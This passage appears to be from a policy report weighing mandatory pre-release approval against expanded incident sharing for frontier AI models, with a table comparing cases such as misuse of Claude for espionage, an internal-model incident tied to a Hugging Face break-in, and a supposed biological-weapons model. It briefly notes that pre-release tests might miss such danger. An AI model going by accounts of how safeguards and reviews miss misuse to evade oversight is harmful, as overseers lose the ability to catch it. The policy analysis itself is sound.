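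If the rules also covered internal use, OpenAI might have had to report the alert of June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The staff on call had traced the activity and thought it acceptable, but an outside reviewer might have recognized the danger. The law would have to define a reportable event clearly enough for tired employees to recognize one.

If the two approaches were combined, companies would have a reason to keep quiet about problems, because their reports may lead to restrictions. The 2015 law deals with this by limiting how regulators may use shared data, and a review based on that data could violate those limits. Congress could avoid the conflict by making reports of serious incidents compulsory and keeping them separate from voluntary sharing. It could also waive fines for companies that report promptly, while still letting reviewers act on the danger itself.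 Similarly, American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations.

The NSA would have a conflict of interest if it tested the models, because it would learn of flaws it could use for spying and might want to keep some of them secret. Secret exploits can leak, as the one used in NotPetya did. A law should set a short deadline for reporting flaws to the people who can fix them, and require a senior official outside the NSA to approve any exception.

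Governments would also have to share information with each other. Arnold and Llerena found that some state laws restrict what officials may pass on about companies' internal use of models. A serious warning could then stay in a state office that has neither the staff nor the authority to act on it.

The table compares the likely effects in each case.

| Case | Required approval | Extended information sharing | Both together |
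|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Can hold back a public release, but fixes no flaws | Gets flaws to maintainers, but cannot delay a release | Maintainers patch the worst flaws during the review |
| Espionage with Claude | Would probably have cleared the model | Lets targets and other AI companies respond, once someone detects the misuse | Reports of misuse lead to new tests of the safeguards |
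| Hugging Face incident | Misses a model that the developer never meant to release | Might have linked the two investigations sooner, but requires no early warning | Helps much more if the law also covers internal use |
| Kimi K3 | Cannot bind a Chinese developer | Can warn the organizations most at risk, but reveals little about downloaded copies | Tests of American models give defenders some months to prepare |
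| Supposed biological-weapons model | Can withhold consent until safeguards improve, if the tests detect the danger | Can stop a banned customer from moving to another company, but offers no patch | Approval limits access at release, and warnings about customers continue afterward |
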